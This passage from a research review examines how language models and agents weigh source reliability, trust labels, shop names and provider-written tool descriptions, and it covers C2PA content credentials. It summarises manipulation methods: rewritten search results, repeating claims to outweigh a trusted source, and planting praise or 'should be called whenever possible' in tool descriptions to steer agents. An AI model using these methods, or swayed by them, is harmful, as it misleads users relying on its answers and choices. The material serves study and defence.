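2. They tell the model what a named news site said the answer was, and ask what it thinks now. The figure is usually false, because they multiply the true answer by a third, a half, two or three. In the remaining cases they leave it correct.
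3. They measure how far the model's answer moved.

The study used 132 news sites, half of them reliable according to a score that combines several organizations' ratings. It tested thirteen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in nearly 670,000 trials.

How far a model moved was almost unrelated to the site's reliability. The correlation between the two, which would be 1 if models always moved furthest for the most reliable sites, ranged from 0.019 to 0.06. Overall, how far models moved correlated slightly more with the site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03).

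These correlations mix questions whose answers differ hugely in size, so they would be low even for a model that distinguished fairly well between reliable and unreliable sources. A better measure compares how far a model's answer moves when the same figure for the same question comes from two different sites. Answers moved further for the more reliable site in only 51 to 52% of such pairs, counting ties as half. If a model always either kept its answer or fully adopted the new figure, 52% would mean it adopted the figure four percentage points more often from the more reliable site.

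Larger and newer models were generally better at judging the figures themselves. GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92% of the time when given a false figure, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-5 was no better than older models at distinguishing sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge a claim, but that judging a source requires knowledge about it, which training may not provide.

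A model might reasonably discount a figure because it has only the user's word that the site published it. To test this, the researchers told two of the models that they had searched the web and "verified" what the site said, but this made no detectable difference. "Verified" was only a provenance label here, since it confirmed who had given the figure, not whether it was right.

### Ratings that models fail to apply

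Models could ignore reliability because they don't know which sites are reliable, or because they know but don't use the knowledge. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these explanations by telling models to rate each site from 0 to 1 and then to move further for reliable sites. The models' ratings correlated moderately well with the professional score (0.41). The distance they moved had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, even though the prompt had told them to follow those ratings. The true value of this second correlation may be lower, because the models saw the claim before rating its source, and a model that doubted the claim could have rated the source lower for that reason.

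Other work also suggests that models know a fair amount about sources. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave a small image-reading model the same news articles under eight mastheads. Its credibility judgments correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings. However, the outlets ranged from *The New York Times* to the *National Enquirer*, which makes them easier to rank than 132 assorted news sites.

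Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompts helped in different ways:

- Asking for a rating first raised the correlation with true reliability from about 0.04 to 0.09.
- Asking the model to weigh the new evidence by its source's reliability, like a statistician updating a belief, also made it more sensitive to sources. But models then changed their answers too readily and gave up correct ones more often.
- Asking the model to check whether its first answer was right helped it keep correct answers.
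- Asking it to think step by step made it better at judging the figures.

They recommend such instructions as an easy precaution, which seems fair, but a correlation of 0.09 is still very low. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a similarly small gain from prompting the open model gpt-oss-20b to assess how trustworthy its retrieved documents were. The model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

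A label can also change a model's reliability ratings without changing its behavior. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) varied only the stated author of a proposed answer. Models rated the answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own, but they corrected every wrong answer regardless of the label. The errors may have been too obvious for the label to matter.

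Models are also swayed by evidence whose flaws they can identify. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, the impossible statistics still gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. Two other kinds of flaw were harder to spot, so the models may have been swayed by those partly because they didn't recognize them.

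Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings only make models more sceptical of everything, but their figures for two of the models look more encouraging. A checklist of what to look for lowered Opus 4.5's reliance on the source, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. For GPT-5.4, the reductions were 0.22 and 0.04. However, the checklist named the exact flaws in advance, which a real user could rarely do.

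### A ranking of invented sources

In Learn2Discern, the model's prior knowledge could affect whether it accepted a figure. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's profession, and the models had to choose between the two versions.

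The researchers first recorded the probability a model gave each answer when neither table had a source. Then they added sources and measured how much the probabilities changed. The sources were newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media accounts such as "@GrantedMortal7505". The researchers showed each pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

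Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The ranking mostly stayed the same when models could answer that the question was impossible to settle.

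All the models gave more weight to a claim from any of these sources, even a random username, than to one marked "No source available". A dishonest publisher may therefore be able to make a claim more persuasive to models by inventing a source, even one with no reputation.

### Repetition against a source label

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against two social media tables, or against one table naming two accounts.

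| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Claim that models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
| One account, with the table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two accounts, named above a single table | 6 points | Government |

The models responded to repeated text much more than to the number of sources. This is a mistake, as likelihood ratios show. Suppose a government agency is 9 times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a social media account is 1.5 times as likely. If the two conflict and both versions seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1, in the agency's favour. A second, independent account that supports the first reduces the odds to 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1. Showing the first account's post again should leave them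 at 6 to 1, because it adds no evidence. Yet repeating the post changed the models' preferences almost as much as adding a second account with its own table, and about five times as much as naming a second account above the same table.

Someone who cannot obtain or forge a trusted label may therefore be able to outweigh it by publishing the same claim on several pages. A stricter issuer can't prevent this, because the unlabelled copies never go through the issuer.

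Telling models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They recorded the probabilities that Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, gave when each table appeared once, then trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice. They also trained the copy to keep its answers close to the original's when nothing was repeated.

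The researchers trained the copy on conflicts between newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. They also prompted it to consider credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
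| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

In the first kind of conflict, the method removed 79.2% of the effect of repetition and kept 72.5% of the original preference. In both kinds, the preference for government sources is now larger than the effect of repetition, so on average one repeated table should no longer reverse that preference.

In this experiment the copies were identical, so software could have deleted the duplicates. Real websites reword what they copy, which makes duplicates harder to find. Deleting every page that agrees with another would also remove independent confirmation. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether their training would work under these conditions.

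### How both studies can be right

Learn2Discern found that models almost ignore how reliable a source is, while Schuster and colleagues found a consistent ranking of sources. But Learn2Discern compared only news sites, which would all hold the same place in Schuster and colleagues' ranking. A model can prefer a government agency to a stranger on social media and still treat newspapers much the same regardless of their reliability.

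The competing claims also differed. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts that their models could not have learned in training, so the source was one of the few cues for choosing between the two tables. In Learn2Discern, the news site's figure competed with the model's own answer. A model may reject a false figure from any site if it is confident in its own answer, or accept a figure from any site if it is only guessing.

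The findings may also be closer in size than they sound. Schuster and colleagues measured changes in probability, which can reveal a preference too weak to change many answers. In Gemma-3-4B, the preference for government over social media was originally only 3.4 points. That is close to the four-point difference Learn2Discern's best models would show if they always either kept their answers or replaced them completely. Gemma-3-4B is one of the smallest models Schuster and colleagues tested, so others may have stronger preferences.

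Both studies found that models favour popular sources. Popularity is a poor substitute for reliability, and it may be easier to fake if a publisher can buy followers.

### Reliability labels on search results

Yang and colleagues, whose rewritten search results misled 14 models in 68% of cases, also tested explicit reliability labels. Agents searched the web with their own queries to answer 418 factual questions. For a question about Germany's current chancellor, for example, the rewritten results named a former one, Olaf Scholz.

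For the label test, the researchers added labels to the wrong results given to six of the models and told the models to consider the labels.

| Label on the wrong results | Share of cases in which models gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source "Reuters" | 72.2% |
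| Source "X" | 71.1% |

The instruction to consider labels may have made models more careful, which could explain why even "High" did not increase the average error. Comparing one label with another avoids this problem. Changing the word "High" to "Low" reduced the error by 4.6 points on average and reduced it in every model. Changing the number from 0.95 to 0.10 reduced it by 2.2 points, and changing the named source from the news agency Reuters to the social network X reduced it by only 1.1.

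Plausibility had a much larger effect than any label. When Yang and colleagues replaced the plausible wrong answer with an answer to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the average error across all 14 models fell from 68% to 13%. In this experiment, correctly marking a document "Low" would have given little protection, though wrongly marking it "High" would also have done little damage.

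Instructions without labels worked about as well. Telling models to check conflicting results with further searches reduced the error from 75.4% to 70.0%, without lowering their accuracy when the search results were correct. Telling them to compare the results with what they already knew reduced it to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy on correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Further training did not help much, as the best of several methods reduced the error by 4.7 points in one model.

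The six models in the label test, which included GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 31B, were fairly small. In a smaller test without labels, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also repeated the wrong answer about half the time, but they might respond to labels differently from the small models.

### When there is no better source

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, no passage in the search results contained the right answer, so a model that heeded a "Low" label could only rely on its memory or search again. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), Ahdritz and Kleiman measured how much a better source helps. They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Wikipedia, the anonymous message board 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document had a web address identifying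 its supposed source, and the prompt told models to ignore untrustworthy documents.

When the only relevant document came from an untrustworthy source, the right response was "I don't know", but GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 repeated the document's answer at least 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repeating it in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the source.

The same models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. GPT-4o failed to give the reliable document's answer in 10 to 34% of cases. o3, which reasons at length before answering, failed in 8% of cases or less for all but one of the 12 pairs of sources. This suggests that models can often distinguish between sources but are poor at leaving a question unanswered. A warning label may work best when the system also fetches a document with a better label.

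The problem returned in longer tasks. When the models wrote a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, 41 to 87% of o3's summaries included the unreliable document's claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noted early in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was unreliable, but gradually stopped taking this into account and used the story anyway. All these models are more than a year old, and Ahdritz and Kleiman gave them at most two relevant documents at once.

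### Newer models and stated track records

A news site's name helps only if the model has learned how reliable the site is. Researchers can instead put the source's track record in the prompt. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then estimated how likely a new forecast was to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100.

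If two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a forecast from someone who is right 90% of the time should be assigned about 40 percentage points more probability than one from someone who is right half the time. Qwen3.5-27B assigned the better forecaster's predictions 41 points more, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them 38 more. GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, assigned them only 19 more, and Llama 3.3 70B only 16.

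Five of the models also gave the better forecaster more credit on other subjects, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, by 18 to 30 points. Llama's difference was only 3 points. The right difference is unknown, because skill at forecasting a river may show little about knowledge of fevers. A trust label has the same problem if its issuer checked a source on one subject and the model relies on that source for another.

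Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol, on disputes between two sources with different records of accuracy. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the model supported. They then swapped the two records, leaving everything else unchanged, to see whether the model switched sides.

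| Model | How often it identified the better record | Change in its choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could tell which source had been more accurate, but they differed widely in whether they acted on it. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record, which is sensible when a model must choose one side and has no stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 gave much more weight to whether the reports came from independent observations, which changed its choices by 70 points, so its low figure for following the better record doesn't mean that it chose at random. Independence hardly affected GPT-6 Sol's choices, perhaps because the records had already determined them.

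Instructions helped more in Zhang and colleagues' experiment than in Learn2Discern. They gave two older Qwen models with 27 billion parameters an organized list of the evidence. Adding a rule for weighing that evidence increased the effect of swapping the records by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other.

These experiments suggest that a label might influence models more if it gave the source's record, such as "18 of 20 claims checked were correct", instead of only the word "verified", though neither study compared the two. The record would also need protection against forgery, because anyone who could edit the numbers could make a model that always follows the better record disbelieve an honest source.

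## How labels and praise sway an agent's choice of product or tool

Reliability labels changed models' factual answers by only a few percentage points in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but labels can have much larger effects when an agent shopping for a user chooses between similar products. A model can ignore a doubtful search result and use a fact it learned in training, but training doesn't provide an answer to which of eight staplers to buy.

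### Badges in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked three models to choose one of eight products for a user with no particular requirements. Across nearly 4,000 pages per model, they randomly varied the products' positions, prices and ratings, and which products had an "Overall Pick" badge or a "Sponsored" tag. The table shows the estimated effects on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

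| Model | Chosen with "Overall Pick" | Chosen with "Sponsored" | Price rise that would cancel the "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 8.9% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 8.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 7.9% | 138% |

On these estimates, the seller of a $20 lamp with the badge could charge between $33 and $48 without losing sales. The researchers placed the badges at random, so the badges carried no information about the products (a likelihood ratio of 1). The agents couldn't know that, and a real shop's badge may well be informative, so their choices weren't necessarily foolish. The result does show how much business the issuer of such a badge could control. The badge had a similar effect when agents received the products as a plain data list instead of a web page.

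A "Sponsored" tag is a provenance label because it shows that someone paid for the product's placement. The tag made agents less likely to choose a product, but payment can also buy a better position. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by 3.4 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.8 in GPT-4.1, while the tag cut them by only 13% and 22%. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

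### When a shop's name works as a trust label

A shop's name is a provenance label, but agents also treat it as a trust label. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 12 models that searched the real web for products, hotels and research papers.

1. The agent searched for something that met a user's requirements and received up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address.
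2. Another model judged which requirements each item met, without seeing where the item came from.
3. The researchers showed the agent the same list repeatedly and rotated it so that every item appeared once in every position.
4. They compared how often the agent selected items from different sources that met the same requirements in the same position.

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three fields, and their preferences were largely the same. For example, all 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer.

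Song and colleagues then compared pairs of items in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from an avoided one, 2% of the time when the sources were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral. These figures are medians and count only cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two items.

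The names caused only part of this preference. When the researchers restored the hidden names, the gap between preferred and avoided sources widened by about 12 points on average. The typical gap among the most common sources was roughly 33 points, so other differences, such as fuller descriptions, probably contributed. The judging model was also given only the title and extract, so it may have missed real advantages.

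Swapping the names on two items gives cleaner evidence because their text stays the same. Agents chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried a preferred shop's name than when it carried an avoided one. The effect was smaller for hotels (3 to 24 points) and papers (9 to 21 points).

#### Identical stories under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models, most of them small, pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and products. Several models, especially the larger ones, had consistent favourites, which they would not have had if they had judged only the content. These models mostly shared the same favourites.

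A forced choice between identical items exaggerates the importance of a name, because the items differ in no other way. Some of the preferences were also sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when the papers were about computer vision.

Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with credentials. All the models favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which measures citations of a journal's recent papers, but some preferred news outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked about them directly, but those with more when it chose between stories. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave its founding date or its age in years. Developers who add a source's credentials to a label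 would therefore need to test how each model responds to the wording.

#### Instructions that work and instructions that don't

Telling an agent to ignore a source's name hardly helps. Khan and colleagues had models choose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about 3,855 real news events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Song and colleagues told five models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices, which changed the rate at which they chose the preferred shop by at most 1.3 points.

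Instructions work better when they tell the agent what to look for. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore a product's position had little effect, but telling them to prioritize price made the "Overall Pick" badge much less influential.

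Agents also rely more on a name when information is missing. Song and colleagues saw agents choose a product with no listed price from a preferred shop, reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, agents chose the preferred shop 3 to 28 percentage points less often, depending on the model. All five models still chose it more than half the time.

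### How training turns a name into a shortcut

Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small open models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the request. The products carried the names of invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, which the models could not have known. In one version of the training data, Kelto's name was on the better product in 80% of pairs.

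The researchers then tested the models on pairs of products that met the request equally well. Models trained on this version, with different shops in Kelto's place, chose the favoured shop 70 to 75% of the time. Models trained with that shop's name on the better product in 20% of pairs chose it 25 to 29% of the time. Models trained on an even split showed no preference.

A name that accompanies the better product 80% of the time is an informative label, with a likelihood ratio of 4. It made sense for the models to learn from it, but they kept using it when the information available to them showed that both products met every requirement.

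Rebalancing the training data removed three models' preference for Amazon. They originally chose it over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54 to 63% of the time. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product in exactly half of the pairs, they chose it 50 to 52% of the time. But this remedy requires someone to judge which product in each pair is better without relying on the marketplace's name.

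### Praise that providers write themselves

Agents usually choose a tool by reading its description, which the tool's provider writes. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two identical tools and changed only one description, adding a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and said that it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B then used the tool with the added sentence more than seven times as often as the other.

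Part of this effect may come from the models following the instruction in the sentence. But the claim to be the most effective tool alone made GPT-4.1 use the tool 4.4 times as often as an otherwise identical one, and Qwen2.5-7B 3.2 times as often. Combining several additions, including a claim of 100,000 users, raised the ratio to more than 11 in both models.

A provider can also invent an endorsement from someone else. Adding the line "Trusted by OpenAI" had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B and a moderate effect on GPT-4.1, but the reasoning model o4-mini correctly used a tool with this line in 76% of cases and an otherwise identical tool without it in 9%. Seven of the ten models in the wider comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the results for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini show that the problem wasn't confined to very small models.

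*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real documentation-search tool for software that advertises the "highest quality" results. The paper reports that a model may call this tool even when the user has asked for a competitor by name.

#### Praise against a checkable fact

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, separated the effect of praise from the effects of instructions and facts. The main results come from two preregistered studies, in which Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to choose between two tools that did the same job. To one tool's description, Wang added either praise or a checkable specification, such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" for a weather tool. Filler text kept the descriptions about equally long, and each pair appeared in both orders.

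| Added to the description | Change in GPT-5.4-nano's choices | Change in GPT-5.4-mini's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A superlative, such as "world-class" | +31 points | +39 points |
| A claim of popularity | +18 points | +16 points |
| Approval from unnamed experts | +7 points | +24 points |
| A promise to delight users | +6 points | +4 points |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 points | +43 points |
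| A checkable specification | +28 points | +40 points |

All four kinds of praise together had a clearly larger effect than the specification in nano and roughly the same effect in mini. Even a single superlative had about as much effect as the specification in both models. The weakest effects, including that of unnamed experts on nano, could be due to chance.

Wang held back some applications and tested them only after fixing the analysis. On these applications, the combined praise added 35 points in nano and 31 in mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect, but this smaller test could have missed all but large effects. The results are also provisional, because independent raters had not finished confirming that the praise contained no checkable claims. In the main test, mini was tested on only three of the 11 applications.

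An earlier exploratory study by Wang, which was not preregistered, tested five models, including larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five favoured sales-heavy descriptions over neutral ones. The sales-heavy descriptions were also longer and hinted at better performance, so the results show the direction of the effect but not how much of it came from praise.

#### Choosing a tool that can't do the job

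Choosing the better-advertised of two equivalent tools does the user little harm, so Wang also praised tools that were unsuitable for the task. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, with or without praise. But praise did increase wrong choices when the tool's numeric limit was too small, such as a maximum of three recipients for an email to 120 people. Nano's share of wrong choices rose from 16% to 51%, and mini's rose from 0% to 21% in the two applications where it was tested. Wang separated numeric limits from other kinds only after seeing the data, so this finding needs confirmation.

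Errors were most common when the comparison took some thought. Given a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit 50% of the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. In the email example, where both limits and the request used the same unit, praise raised the error rate only from 0% to 20%.

### Structured fields

One possible remedy is to replace the provider's prose with structured fields that list every tool's function and limits under the same headings. For tasks with a numeric limit, nano chose the suitable tool 49% of the time when it read prose that praised the weaker tool, and 88% of the time when it read fields without praise. Wang preregistered the comparison between formats and the prediction that fields would help most with numeric limits.

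That comparison both replaced the prose with fields and removed the praise. A later breakdown, which was not preregistered, separates the two changes.

| Format | Suitable tool chosen, no praise | Suitable tool chosen, weaker tool praised |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Without praise, nano did almost as well with prose as with fields. Deleting the praise would therefore have achieved most of the improvement, and fields helped mainly by making the praise less harmful. For mini, fields made no difference while the praise remained, but removing the praise raised correct choices from 87% to 100%.

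Fields also reduced the influence of list order. With identical descriptions, both models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Wang recommends that registries randomize the order as well, because an agent with little other information may choose the first tool listed.

Measures that left the praise in place were less reliable in Wang's exploratory study. Marking the sales-heavy tool "Sponsored" reduced its share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models but barely affected DeepSeek-V3. A warning that some tools came from commercial partners made a clear difference only to Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it reduced the share by 12 points.

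### Why providers gain little by earning a claim

A provider's praise of its own tool is a trust label that no third party has issued. Providers of bad tools can use it as easily as providers of good ones, so once every provider does, its likelihood ratio falls to 1 and it no longer helps an agent tell good tools from bad. Fear of being caught can keep a rating agency honest, but it doesn't restrain these providers, because nobody can prove that a tool is not "world-class".

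Suppose two equally good weather tools compete for traffic worth $1,000 a month, and agents choose as nano did. If both use plain descriptions, each provider earns about $500. The table shows what one provider earns if it alone changes its description.

| Provider's choice | Income from traffic | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Praise | $940 | $0 | $940 |
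| Specification confirmed by an inspector | $780 | $200 | $580 |

The inspection is worth buying if praise is unavailable, but praise brings in more and costs nothing. The competitor has the same reason to add praise, and once both add it, each is back to $500. Wang describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each provider gains by praising its tool whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither spent anything on praise. With two tools and nano as the agent, Wang calculates that praise is worth adding unless it costs more than 92% of a provider's fair share of the traffic.

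Hiding the praise would make the $200 inspection profitable, but inventing the specification would be more profitable. The specifications in Wang's study could in principle be checked, but nobody had checked them and the agents couldn't. Fields therefore encourage providers to do the work they claim to have done only if the registry verifies the entries. Wang acknowledges this but did not test verification or a complete registry. None of these experiments directly compared a provider's own praise with a label that agents knew came from an independent inspector, so they don't show that agents would ignore such a label.

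### Descriptions written from a tool's code

Ye and colleagues propose replacing the provider's description of a tool with one that a language model writes from the tool's code. Their system, TRUSTDESC, does this in three stages.

1. Software finds the parts of the code that the tool can actually run, and a language model removes what is irrelevant.
2. The system deletes the programmer's comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words from them, so that a provider can't hide advertising in the code. A language model then describes what the code does.
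3. An agent runs the tool on tasks that test the description, and the system deletes any statement that fails.

The third stage caught a mistake about a spreadsheet tool. The model had written that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula, but the tool returned an error when the agent tried a formula without one. The system removed the claim and told users to include the sign.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 real tools. Agents completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones. The comparison may slightly favour the generated descriptions, because the researchers derived half of the tasks from them. The cheapest of the three commercial models produced a description in 26 seconds for about 1.3 cents.

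The researchers also made worse copies of 12 tools and had agents choose between each copy and its original. If the descriptions had been identical, the agents would have had no basis for choosing. With generated descriptions, they chose copies with one feature disabled 19% of the time and copies with two disabled 15% of the time, but they chose copies without security checks 42% of the time. A missing safeguard is easy to overlook in a summary of what a tool does, so a generated description can't replace a security review.

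A provider could still try to influence the description through the names it uses in the code. Ye and colleagues had a language model revise such names over 15 rounds. The altered tools' share of choices ranged from 45% to 67%, with no upward trend. This is only partly reassuring, because a provider would keep its most successful version. But each round had fewer than 50 tasks, so luck may explain much of the best result.

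The method also requires access to the code, which rules out many tools that run on a provider's own computers. It assumes the code is not malicious and leaves that check to other software. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving agents records of each tool's past behavior, collected by a trusted third party or from many agents. Such records could cover tools whose code is secret. But scores from users or agents could inflate, as freelancers' ratings did, so a log of completed and failed tasks would be safer.

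## Audits of labels on media, datasets and tool registries

In most of the experiments on language models, researchers invented the labels or decided which items would carry them. Photographs, training datasets and agents' tools already carry labels assigned outside experiments. The evidence on these labels is mainly documented failures and counts of missing or wrong labels.

### How Content Credentials record a file's history

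C2PA calls its provenance labels Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes three parts of a credential.

1. Assertions are statements about the file. Every credential needs at least two: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the record to this particular file.
2. The claim connects the assertions to the signer.
3. The signature makes any later change to the record detectable.

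Suppose a newspaper crops a signed photo. The editing software writes a new credential that lists the original as an "ingredient". It also checks the original's credential and stores the result. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, readers who receive only the cropped photo can see that this check took place but can't repeat it in full, so they depend on the last signer. If someone edits a photo with software that ignores credentials, the standard still lets a later program add a new one, and the file can count as trusted because of who signed last.

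Credentials often don't survive publication, because social networks resize pictures and discard the attached record. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it from the picture itself, using either an invisible watermark, which hides an identifier in the image, or a fingerprint, a code computed from what the image looks like. Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. In the webinar *Beyond the spec*, the chief technology officer of Digimarc, which sells watermarks, said that heavy AI editing can destroy watermarks because it regenerates every pixel.

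### Who may sign

In the core C2PA standard, the signer is a product such as a camera, an editing program or an image generator. A credential can show which model of camera took a picture, but not who took it. C2PA left people out to protect their privacy, but the World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms still includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

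Separate schemes identify people and organizations. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of news publishers with verified identities, including Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, signs its material so that viewers can check whether a clip bearing its name came from it. A provenance label works well here because viewers are only checking where the clip came from.

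A company that wants its product to sign files must first join C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the company signs a legal agreement, submits diagrams and documents about the product's security, and answers questions from the programme's staff. If C2PA accepts the product, it adds the product to a public list, and the company can then get a signing certificate from any certificate authority on C2PA's trust list, which is still growing. Checking software in the programme must consult the same trust list. Irdeto (2026), a security company, announced that it had joined the programme in April 2026.

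Each certificate also records an assurance level, which shows how well the product protects its signing key and its records. There are currently two levels, and the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones has reached the higher one. Someone relying on these certificates could therefore treat a file from a well-protected phone differently from one signed by a less secure program.

#### Incentives to be strict

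The certificate authorities set their own fees, so they earn more by issuing more certificates, but they can sell them only for products that C2PA has approved. This is an important difference from credit ratings, where the agency that collected the fee also made the judgment.

Google (2025), which both issues certificates and makes signing apps, argues that certificate authorities have an incentive to certify only genuine apps, because bad actors would otherwise undermine the whole system. Yang and Yip's model of grade inflation suggests that this incentive is weak. All the authorities share one label, so a careless one keeps its fees but bears only a fraction of the harm. The threat of removal from the trust list should work better, since a removed authority would lose its business in these certificates.

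The programme's own checks were weak at first. Scott Perry, who helped design the programme's governance, said in a briefing shortly before the launch (Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15*, 2025) that companies would at first simply assert that they met the requirements. C2PA could not yet enforce the requirements and planned to add independent attestation later. In 2026, Dom Guinard, who co-chairs a C2PA working group and works for the certificate authority SSL.com, still described audits like those of website certificate authorities as something the programme might move towards. Staff question applicants about their documents, but a document review can miss a fault that appears only when someone tries to fool the product.

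Companies that want to sign media also help run C2PA. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* says that Sony, which sells cameras that sign photos, co-chairs C2PA's steering committee. C2PA has only one official list of trusted certificate authorities, whereas browser makers keep separate lists and can disagree. None of this shows that C2PA has favoured a member, and its conforming products are public, so outsiders can test them.

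#### The move to a stricter list

Until the end of 2025, C2PA's checking website used an interim list of signers. Guinard said it had been "fairly easy" to get a certificate under the old arrangements, which led critics to complain that people could impersonate a tool or organization. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under it remain valid indefinitely under the old rules, but C2PA encourages software makers to show users which list a signature depends on.

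X loosened the standard for its blue badge but kept the design. C2PA has instead tightened its standard, and it encourages but does not require programs to make the difference visible. If a program shows the same symbol for both lists, the old, easily obtained certificates benefit from the reputation of the new ones.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

In September 2025 a photographer produced a false Content Credential without breaking any cryptographic standards. C2PA's *FAQs* say that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current standards, which is infeasible.

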